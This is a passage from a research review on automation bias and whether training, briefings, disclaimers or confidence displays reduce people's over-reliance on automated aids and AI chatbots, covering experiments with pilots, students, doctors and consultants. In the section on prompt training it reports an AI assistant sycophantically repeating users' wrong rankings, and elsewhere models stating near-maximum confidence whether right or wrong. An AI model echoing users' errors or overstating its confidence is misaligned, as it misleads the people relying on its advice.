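The difference at the first missed fault is large, although the groups were small. The percentages correspond to eight of ten people in one group and two of eleven in the other, a difference that would be unlikely by chance (*p* < 0.01). The people who had only heard a warning did much better at the second missed fault, apparently because they had learned from the first what they had not learned from the warning.

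Their earlier mistake was partly understandable, because after the warning they had seen the aid detect 19 faults in a row, ten in practice and nine in the main session. The warning gave no failure rate, so they had little reason to expect the aid to miss the next fault. Practice with an aid that always works can weaken the effect of a warning.

People who experienced missed alarms learned to watch the system when the aid was silent, but not to check its diagnoses. Checking would have been useful, since people who later rejected the false diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) exposed trainees to false diagnoses instead. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely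 when it seemed to be working normally.

People therefore adjusted their trust in the function that had failed, which Lee and See would call high functional specificity. This is reasonable, because an alarm that misses some faults may still correctly diagnose the ones it detects. But it means trainers should include failures of every function they want people to check. For example, practising a takeover request gives drivers experience of a working alarm but does not prepare them for one that fails to go off.

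Bahner and colleagues conclude that omission and commission errors are independent, partly because people who made one were not significantly more likely to make the other. With 23 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate connection. It also does not fully explain why training reduced omissions. The trained group checked more readings on average, but the people who caught the first fault the automation missed had not checked significantly more than those who overlooked it. Those who caught it may have chosen more useful readings to check or interpreted them better.

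The training may work less well in a real control room. The aid missed one fault in five during practice, and the main session took place the same day. A real alarm may miss far fewer faults, so the training's effect could fade over months without a failure. Trainers could expose people to many artificial failures, but then people might check too much and neglect other work. Bahner and colleagues do not report how the extra checking affected the side tasks.

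### Warning people about their own tendency

People can be warned about human behaviour as well as about the machine. In a second experiment with the flying task, Skitka tested whether knowing about automation bias helps people avoid it. The 144 participants formed 96 crews of one or two people. All of them knew that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate.

One group heard that they could check the aid's instructions, and a second group heard that they must. The third group also had to check them, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent both. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

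| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 |
| Told that they must check, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

The explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the first group, but people still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. None of the training significantly changed omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member had a detectable effect on either type of error. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) likewise reports that training focused on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

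Whether the explanation works better than a firm instruction to check is less clear. Skitka reports that the third group made significantly fewer commission errors than the other two. But a simple recalculation from the averages and standard deviations, assuming 32 crews in each group, gives a *p*-value of about 0.004 against the first group and about 0.14 against the second. The full training package probably helped, but the difference between the second and third groups could be due to chance.

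The warning may have affected only commission errors because a wrong instruction gives people something to check. To avoid an omission error, they have to keep looking at the gauges when nothing prompts them, while also using the joystick. However, this does not explain why the "Verify" prompt failed. Perhaps people stopped noticing it because it appeared beside both correct and incorrect instructions.

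Experienced professionals can over-rely on automation too. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tried to improve professional pilots' performance by making some of them accountable for it, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

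Some pilots also remembered seeing expected cues that were not there. These pilots could honestly report that they had checked the aid and found confirmation. Trainers should therefore record what people look at, as Bahner and colleagues did, rather than ask them afterwards whether they checked.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on both problems. It concludes that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It also concludes that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

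Training did not eliminate over-reliance in these experiments. Even after the most successful training, 18% of Bahner and colleagues' participants overlooked the first fault that the automation missed, and Skitka's participants followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions they received. An employer should not use training as the only protection against a dangerous failure.

But the conclusion is too strong if it means that training doesn't help. Skitka's training reduced commission errors, and the training by Bahner and colleagues, including Manzey, reduced omission errors. Each left the other kind of error about as common as before. Neither experiment combined an explanation of automation bias with practice failures of both kinds, so they don't show how much a fuller programme would achieve. Both tested students, for a few hours at most after training, so they are weak evidence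 for a general claim about what training can do.

Simple practice with an aid that works gives people more reasons to trust it, so it is not surprising that such practice fails to cure complacency. This finding may not apply to practice in which the aid fails, because people then see evidence that it can be wrong.

Later work supports this distinction. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied how automation bias develops as people gain experience with an aid, and found that failures affected people more strongly than reliable operation did. Chen and colleagues similarly found that experience of the warning system changed behaviour, while a description did not. People still made errors after experiencing failures, so the later studies limit the 2010 conclusion but do not overturn it.

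Manzey and colleagues also identify three ways in which people follow false advice. Some do not check all the relevant information, some see the contradiction but discount it, and some look at the information without taking it in. Skitka's engine experiment suggested that failing to look was the main problem, but it cannot be the only one, because about a fifth of those who accepted the false diagnosis in the life-support simulation had looked at every reading they needed to reject it.

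Telling these people to check more would not have helped, because they had already checked. They might have done better with practice in working out what each reading should be if the diagnosis were correct and comparing that with the actual reading.

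## Does explaining an AI system's confidence help people use it?

Telling people that an AI system is overconfident stops them from following some of its wrong answers, but also some of its right ones. In the most detailed experiment, their decisions did not improve overall. People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score by seeing many examples with immediate feedback. But neither explanation nor practice can help if a system is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, and some recent language models come close to that.

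### What should "90% confident" mean?

If a system's confidence is accurate, about 90 of every 100 answers it labels "90%" will be right. The number describes the whole group, so one wrong answer at 90% does not show that the number is inaccurate.

People interpret AI confidence percentages in different ways. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who used AI chatbots. Some thought the percentage was the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so they didn't need to. Several switched between interpretations within one interview. Even a briefing that only defined the number could therefore clear up some confusion.

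Explaining what an AI's confidence number means is not enough if the number is inaccurate. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 100 with 60%, but only 70% of the first group and 55% of the second are correct. A briefing could teach people to read 90% as 70% and 60% as 55%. The drop in their Brier score, a measure of prediction error, would show how much this improved their predictions.

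| What the person does | Predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the numbers at face value | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.250 |
| Knows only the AI's average accuracy | 0.625 every time | 0.234 |
| Knows the conversion | 0.70 and 0.55 | 0.229 |

Taking the AI's stated confidence at face value is no better than answering "50%" every time. Converting the numbers helps, but about three-quarters of the improvement comes from knowing the AI's average accuracy. The rest depends on answers given at 90% confidence being right more often than answers given at 60%. If both were right 62.5% of the time, the best advice would be to ignore the stated confidence.

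Better predictions do not always lead to better decisions. Suppose people have to choose between their own answer and the AI's, and pick whichever seems more likely to be right. If their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the conversion has these effects:

| User's own accuracy | Without the conversion | With the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Follows the AI at both levels | No change |
| 65% | Follows the AI only at 90% | No change |
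| 80% | Follows the AI only at 90% | Never follows the AI, and gains 10 points on the answers shown at 90% |

Converting the displayed figure to the true one changes a decision only when the user's own accuracy lies between the two. In this example, it would help a fairly skilled user much more than a novice, who should follow the AI anyway.

### Reading confidence without a separate briefing

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that an accurate confidence cue made people's trust more selective but did not improve their decisions. Seventy-two online workers used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Half saw how many times out of 10 the AI's prediction was correct for similar individuals, a wording that explained the number as well as displaying it. All participants had 20 practice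 cases with feedback.

People who saw the AI's confidence followed it more often when that confidence was above 80%. However, they were right only 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI, and were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level. Low confidence indicated that a case was difficult, but people found those cases difficult too, so they had no better answer of their own.

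People also follow unreliable confidence cues. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI. Each piece of advice came with an Italian phrase expressing high, moderate or slight confidence. Nobody told participants how well these phrases matched the AI's accuracy. The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, but by only 2 points when it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

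Fregosi and colleagues call these two kinds of advice calibrated and miscalibrated, although calibration is a property of many answers together. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low confidence label, eight had a label that matched the advice, high when it was correct and low when it was wrong. The labels were hardly better than chance, so explaining what the phrases meant could not have made them useful, though a warning to ignore them might have helped.

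Showing that an AI has low confidence can also make people reject good advice. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, low AI confidence reduced clinicians' trust in the AI and their agreement with it. They took longer and performed slightly worse, unlike the pilots whose live confidence display helped them. Under-reliance seems a more likely cause than over-reliance, the paper's explanation, because the clinicians were following the AI less.

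Not every experiment shows a strong response to confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help and found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. In Warren and colleagues' experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source indicators had a small effect on how they perceived a chatbot's response, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the response was correct.

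Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that users' confidence in their own judgment moved towards the AI's displayed confidence. This makes it harder for people to decide whether to follow the AI, because they need a realistic view of their own accuracy to do so.

### What language models know and what users think they know

Chatbots often show no confidence score, so users have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well they do this. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from three language models and estimated the probability that each answer was correct, without seeing the model's internal confidence. The researchers then compared these estimates with that internal confidence, calculated from the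 probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

They measured expected calibration error and AUC. To calculate the calibration error, they grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. In the example above, the error is half of 0.20 plus half of 0.05, or 0.125. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If ties count as half, the AUC in the example is 0.58. Teaching people the conversion could reduce the calibration error to zero, but the AUC would stay at 0.58 because the conversion does not change which answers have the higher confidence.

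| Model and questions | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

These models are old, but the comparison shows that a model can have useful information about its accuracy that its explanations don't convey. Users also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. A briefing that told them to trust chatbots less might correct the overestimate, but it would not help them tell which answers were wrong.

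In a second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones had 34, while some answers had no explanation. People's AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A briefing could warn people not to treat length as evidence that an answer is correct, but the researchers did not test one.

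The researchers varied the opening of the models' explanations to describe the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer, and people's confidence changed accordingly. When the researchers kept only the cases in which this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, without anyone having to explain the phrases. Rewording succeeded where a general warning could not because it gave users information about each answer.

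However, the researchers selected the matching cases afterwards, so no participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently followed its internal confidence. People might respond differently to one that did. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were also no better in the selected cases. Like the people predicting incomes, most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to do better than the model. When participants changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

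### Telling people that the confidence is wrong

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a briefing can help people use a miscalibrated AI. Participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final choice. People were right about 65% of the time on their own. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

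There were two experiments, each with 126 people. In both, participants did ten practice tasks, answered a survey and then did 30 more tasks without feedback. In the first experiment, they practised without feedback too. In the second, they had a briefing with three parts:

1. Before practising, they read that the AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, with a definition and an example. They had to stay on the page for at least 10 seconds and tick a box to show that they understood.
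2. After each practice task, they learned whether their final answer was correct.
3. After all ten, they learned how accurate they and the AI had been.

Without the briefing, people struggled to notice that the AI's confidence was too high or too low. They followed more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one. Most people who received the briefing identified the fault, but this is weak evidence that they understood it, because they had just read the answer and the survey repeated the briefing's definitions and examples.

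The table shows how briefed participants performed in the 30 main tasks. The last column is the difference in accuracy between their first and final answers.

| AI | Average confidence | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 60% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| Well calibrated | 70% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| Overconfident | 80% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

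Misuse means switching to the AI's answer when it is wrong, and disuse means not switching to it when it is right. The high disuse rates seem to include tasks in which the participant already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. If so, even someone who accepted every correct suggestion would have a disuse rate of about 65%.

For the overconfident AI, misuse was significantly lower with the briefing (*p* = 0.006), but disuse was higher (80% versus 73%, *p* = 0.003), and the gain in accuracy did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.62). For the underconfident AI, the briefing had no significant effect on misuse, disuse or accuracy. With 42 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a change of 2 or 3 points in accuracy, but there was no sign of a large benefit.

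Briefed participants also trusted the predictions of both miscalibrated AIs less than those of the well-calibrated one, although all three were equally accurate. Some loss of trust in the overconfident AI made sense, since it was less accurate than it appeared. But people who learned that an AI was more accurate than its confidence suggested had no good reason to trust its predictions less. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and low confidence as a lack of skill.

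The wording of the briefing may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the AI in the experiment was overconfident by only 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from its average confidence of 80% would estimate its accuracy at 60%, worse than the average person, and would have good reason to ignore it. Its true accuracy of 70% was a reason to follow it. Participants did learn the AI's accuracy after the practice tasks, but some may have remembered the example better. This cannot explain the result for the underconfident AI, because the example of underconfidence should have made people rely on it more. "Unconfident" may have sounded like a defect, and the briefing did not make clear that this AI deserved more trust than its scores suggested.

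The briefed and unbriefed people also took part in separate experiments, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the briefing. For example, 36% of the briefed people who used the overconfident AI had a master's degree, compared with 12% of the unbriefed ones. The briefing combined a statement with feedback, so we can't tell from these results what either would have done alone.

Li and colleagues defined calibration by averages, so participants could not learn from the briefing whether an answer with a high score was more likely to be correct than one with a low score. They needed to know this to choose between answers.

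### Learning the conversion from feedback

People can learn to interpret an AI's confidence scores without an explanation. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's judgment of which colour of moving dots was more common, along with its confidence. Participants said whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether they were correct. The two colours were equally common, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time. The table shows how often participants were correct.

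| AI's confidence | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, with low confidence for right answers | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the conversion in people's heads with an equation. If *c* is the displayed confidence and *v* is the probability that the person gives to the AI being right, then

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

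Here *b* is the person's baseline trust, and *w* is how much weight they give to differences in confidence. Someone who takes the score at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. On average, participants began with *b* at about 0.60 and *w* at 0.69, so they read a confidence of 50% as about 65%. After each trial, they adjusted both values according to how wrong they had been.

For the AI that is right 70% of the time when it shows 90% confidence and 55% of the time when it shows 60%, *b* should be about 0.05 and *w* about 0.36. A person should therefore give differences in its confidence only about a third of their apparent weight. If the AI were right equally often at both levels, *w* should be zero, and if it were right less often at the higher level, *w* should be negative.

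Participants found the reversed scale hard to learn. In the last 20 trials, 44% of that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with under 15% of each of the other groups. Nobody was told that the scale ran backwards, though a single sentence saying so might have helped that group a lot.

These results are more encouraging than those with the city photographs, but the task was much easier to learn. Participants had 50 trials with feedback instead of ten, and the confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect user could have been correct 97% of the time. Participants also did not have to weigh the AI's answer against their own knowledge. The experiment shows that people can learn a conversion from practice, but it does not show that they would learn one at work without such immediate feedback.

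### Explaining the uncertainty in more detail

A briefing can also explain why the AI is uncertain about a particular answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. The explanations did not significantly change how confident people were in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI.

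Without an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, people's average confidence was already higher when the AI was certain (5.88 out of 7) than when it was not (5.68). With an explanation, the averages were almost the same, at 5.87 and 5.68. These are people's own ratings, so the explanation could still have affected what they did.

Showing uncertainty in finer detail can be harmful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking the uncertain parts of a language model's answer. Marking small pieces of text, such as single words, made people agree with the AI more without making them better at finding its errors. Marking uncertain relations made people click fewer links and search the web less. They may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking, much like the interviewee who thought a confident chatbot had already verified its answer. Anyone briefing users on such marks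 should therefore tell them that unmarked text may also be wrong.

### How good is current models' stated confidence?

The value of briefing users on a language model's confidence depends on the model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared the confidence that AI models stated, from 0 to 100, with how often their answers were right. This table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol on questions with buried evidence.

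| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–79 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 80–89 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 90–100 | 118 | 96 | 22 |

In the highest-confidence group, the model's average confidence was 98.4, but only 81% of its answers were right. A briefing could tell users to treat a score of 98 as an 81% chance of being right, but this would not help them find the 22 wrong answers in that group. Advising users to check every answer scored below 90 would be sound, but would catch only four of the 26 errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its answers over more confidence levels. It was close to calibrated when the evidence was not buried and mildly overconfident when it was, so a user could learn more from its scores.

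*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.103, though it was consistently underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, at 0.367, and its confidence was usually either near 25% or above 80%. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Telling users to discount any AI's stated confidence would therefore help with GPT-5.6-sol but hurt with Claude Opus 4.6. A briefing written for one model could also become wrong when a company replaces it with another.

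For some small models, converting the stated confidence into another figure would not help. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. These models' internal probabilities separate right from wrong answers substantially better than the percentages they state.

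Even when a developer knows how to convert displayed confidence into actual accuracy, teaching users the conversion may not be the best way to apply it. If a system is right 70% of the time when it displays 90%, the developer could make it display 70%. Li and colleagues also consider better-calibrated scores the fundamental solution. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) offers some support. In its experiment, users saw several kinds of scores for an AI's explanations, all with the same message about what the score meant. The scores' calibration error explained about 60% of the variation in users' accuracy and about as much of the variation in their over-reliance.

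Correcting the displayed confidence number would not make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Developers need a better signal for that, such as the internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues used. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) identify conditions in which people make better decisions with a less accurate AI because its confidence is a better guide to which answers are right.

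A briefing is still useful when the developer's figures do not apply to the user's own work. A law firm, for example, could check a few hundred of an AI's answers to questions from the firm's staff, then tell staff how often the answers at each confidence level were right. The firm would have to repeat the check whenever the model changed.

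## Does general training in AI's limits reduce over-reliance?

Lessons and warnings about AI's limits sometimes lead people to follow fewer wrong answers, but seldom make them much better at telling wrong answers from right ones. The clearest improvement came from teaching people where one image-recognition system was strong or weak, but the same method had no effect on a second task. Doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when a chatbot gave them wrong advice, although their trial cannot show whether the training helped.

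General training covers the AI system or the user's own judgment, rather than the meaning of one displayed signal. It can be facts about how AI models fail, worked examples of where a particular model fails, feedback on users' own accuracy, or a standing warning beside every answer. Results are mixed, possibly because people who know where a system fails can reject its advice selectively, while people who have only heard that it can fail become warier of all its advice. To test this, researchers have to count separately how often people follow right and wrong advice.

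### Warnings beside the answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, counted both. Their 400 online participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in two photographed jars. They then saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o, chosen at random, and could change their answers. Each participant saw the advice in one of four forms:

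- The control group saw it unmodified.
- A second group also saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information".
- A third group saw red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability.
- A fourth group saw the reasoning but had to work out the recommended answer for themselves.

The table covers only cases where a participant's first answer disagreed with the AI. For the jars, participants count as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards the AI's figure.

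| Form of the advice | LSAT: followed good advice | LSAT: followed bad advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the LSAT questions, highlighting words and leaving out the answer each made people follow bad advice significantly less often. Each also seemed to make people follow good advice less often, though those drops were not significant. On the jar task, people who had to work out the answer followed good and bad advice equally often.

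Whether this kind of caution is worthwhile depends on how good the advice is. Let *a* be the share of disagreements in which the AI's answer is better than the user's. If a warning lowers the rate of following bad advice by *x* and the rate of following good advice by *y*, people make more correct choices about whether to follow the AI only if

(1 − *a*) × *x* > *a* × *y*, which is the same as *a* < *x* / (*x* + *y*)

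For the highlighting on the LSAT questions, *x* was 18 points and *y* was 14, so the highlighting helped only if the AI was better in fewer than 56% of disagreements. For the missing answer, the limit was 70%. If the AI were better in 80% of disagreements, both would do more harm than good, assuming the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

The disclaimer's effect on the LSAT questions does not fit the explanation, but it could easily be due to chance. Although the disclaimer was completely general, people who saw it followed less bad advice and, if anything, slightly more good advice. The ratio of the good-advice rate to the bad-advice rate rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (*p* = 0.04). But Bo and colleagues compared this ratio 12 times across their tasks and measures, and this was the only result below 0.05. On the jars, the disclaimer lowered both rates, as general caution should. People who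 saw the disclaimer also spent about as long on the advice as people who did not, which makes it less likely that they were reasoning more carefully.

Participants saw the disclaimer only four times in a session that typically lasted about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it over time. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the same concern about AI products, which often repeat a standard disclaimer under many kinds of response. Skitka's constant "Verify" prompt had no detectable effect even within one experiment.

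### Lessons on how AI fails

Chiang and Yin (2022) tested machine learning lessons on non-experts in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. According to *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), Chiang and Yin concluded that tutorials in a suitable form can help some people rely on a model more appropriately.

In a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, a brief session taught people that a model may perform differently on different data. The session reduced their over-reliance on the model for data unlike its training data. This fits the explanation, because the session gave people a type of case to watch for. The result would fit better if people also kept following the model on data similar to its training data, but a drop in over-reliance alone does not show whether they did.

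Lessons can raise people's self-rated AI literacy without changing their trust any more than a control activity does. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played a language model going through training, while 133 others did a control activity. The role-players then rated their own AI literacy higher than the control group did (55.2 vs. 51.4, *p* < 0.001). But trust fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 among the role-players and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the control group, perhaps because both activities covered AI's limitations.

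Lower trust may not protect people either. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment that tried to discredit AI as a source before people saw misinformation from it. People's general trust in AI fell, but the misinformation influenced their reasoning just as much. This result counts against the explanation, because general caution should at least have reduced reliance on bad information.

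A short workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model to solve science problems (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026). Pupils who attended were less likely than a control group to accept prompts that left out necessary information, and they asked more follow-up questions when the first prompt was likely to produce a poor answer. They were only slightly better overall than the control group at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones. They may therefore have become more reluctant to accept any prompt, although they seem to have been more selective about when to ask follow-up questions.

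Training can also improve the advice itself, because a language model's answer depends partly on what the user types. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 participants did ranking tasks about survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People who began with worse rankings got worse advice, because the assistant tended to repeat their mistakes. The participants then received training in writing prompts, either general or focused on sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user). After the training, the assistant copied fewer wrong rankings and gave better advice, but some of the users' errors still affected its advice. Measuring only reliance would miss this benefit, since people could follow the AI just as often as before and still do better.

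Familiarity with AI is a poor substitute for training. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more or were more familiar with them were less accurate, while people who were more sceptical or digitally literate were more accurate. These are correlations, so they do not show that teaching scepticism would have the same effect. Trust and familiarity were not linked to lower accuracy when the chatbot was right, so scepticism probably has a downside too. Even expertise may not be enough. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), some people who could usually do the task themselves, and who understood that the system's confidence was very low, still followed its wrong recommendation.

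### Trained professionals and wrong advice

The most realistic test of trained users is a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, which Qazi and colleagues (2025) report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors had access to error-free recommendations, and the other half had access to recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

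Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given partly flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both groups had sound advice in three of the six cases, so the gap in the other three was probably about 28 points, assuming the errors made no difference in the cases with sound advice.

Every doctor in the trial had received the training, so the results don't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done much worse, or equally well. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors, has the same limitation.

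Qazi and colleagues also had no group that worked without AI. The errors probably misled some doctors, but even a doctor who ignored a wrong recommendation would tend to score lower than one who was shown the right answer. The 14-point gap combines the harm from following bad advice, which is over-reliance, with the loss of good advice. A trial could separate these effects by testing trained and untrained doctors with sound advice, flawed advice and no advice.

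Training people to use AI effectively without teaching them where it fails may make over-reliance worse. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 373 management consultants a business problem (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*). The researchers designed the problem so that GPT-4 would probably reach the wrong conclusion if given only the instructions and files.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence rating |
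|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4, with videos and documents on using it well | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI. The consultants who had received the materials were right least often, but their work was rated the most coherent, which could make their mistakes harder for a manager to spot. The difference in correctness between the two GPT-4 groups is inconclusive because a simple recalculation from the group sizes gives a *p*-value of about 0.08. On a separate set of tasks that suited GPT-4, the materials improved the quality of the work from 5.68 to 5.86 out of 10 (*p* = 0.014). An employer who tested the training only on such tasks would miss the possible harm.

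### Teaching people where one system fails

Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a way to find a system's strengths and weaknesses and teach them to users. It has three steps:

1. An algorithm compares the AI's answers and people's earlier decisions with the correct answers. It looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little.
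2. A language model describes each group in words. To make the description precise, it compares cases inside the group with similar ones outside it. For example, it might describe a group of images as clear, uncongested highways at night.
3. In each lesson, the user answers an example from the group and learns whether they and the AI were right. They then read the group's description, how accurate people and the AI are on it, and whether to use the AI's answer there. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

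Mozannar and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs with the help of an image-recognition system. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with the help of GPT-3.5. Everyone, including people who received no lessons, read a card that gave the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of case. Some people also saw live recommendations on whether to use the AI's answer. The table shows the share of correct answers.

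| Condition | Photographs | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, after the card | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after the card and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, after the card, with live recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, after the card and lessons, with live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

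For the photographs, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points compared with the card alone (*p* = 0.042, corrected for multiple tests). People who received the lessons also chose the AI's answer more often, in 25.5% of cases against 16.5%. Training that covers a system's strengths as well as its weaknesses therefore does not have to lower reliance. But Mozannar and colleagues do not report results separately for right and wrong advice, so people may have improved mainly by following more good advice rather than by rejecting more bad advice.

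It is also unclear how much the descriptions contributed. Another group practiced with feedback but no descriptions, on sets of cases found by a different algorithm. This group reached 80.4%, not significantly better than the card alone. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit did not come only from familiarity with the task. However, the difference between 82.6% and 80.4% could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.25 by a simple recalculation).

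The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations often showed when an answer was uncertain, so the lessons had less to add. The AI was also 20 points more accurate than people working alone. As with the income predictions, people who knew its weak subjects might still have had no better answer of their own.

A tutorial can also teach people the patterns a model has learned, to use in their own judgment. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried this with a model that distinguishes deceptive from genuine writing. In their second experiment, people trusted the model's correct predictions more than its incorrect ones, but adding guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy did not significantly change their trust. Participants found the tutorial useful but could not see why certain words counted as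 deceptive or genuine. When people don't understand a pattern, it is hard for them to apply it to a new case or to question it when it is wrong.

### Feedback on people's own accuracy

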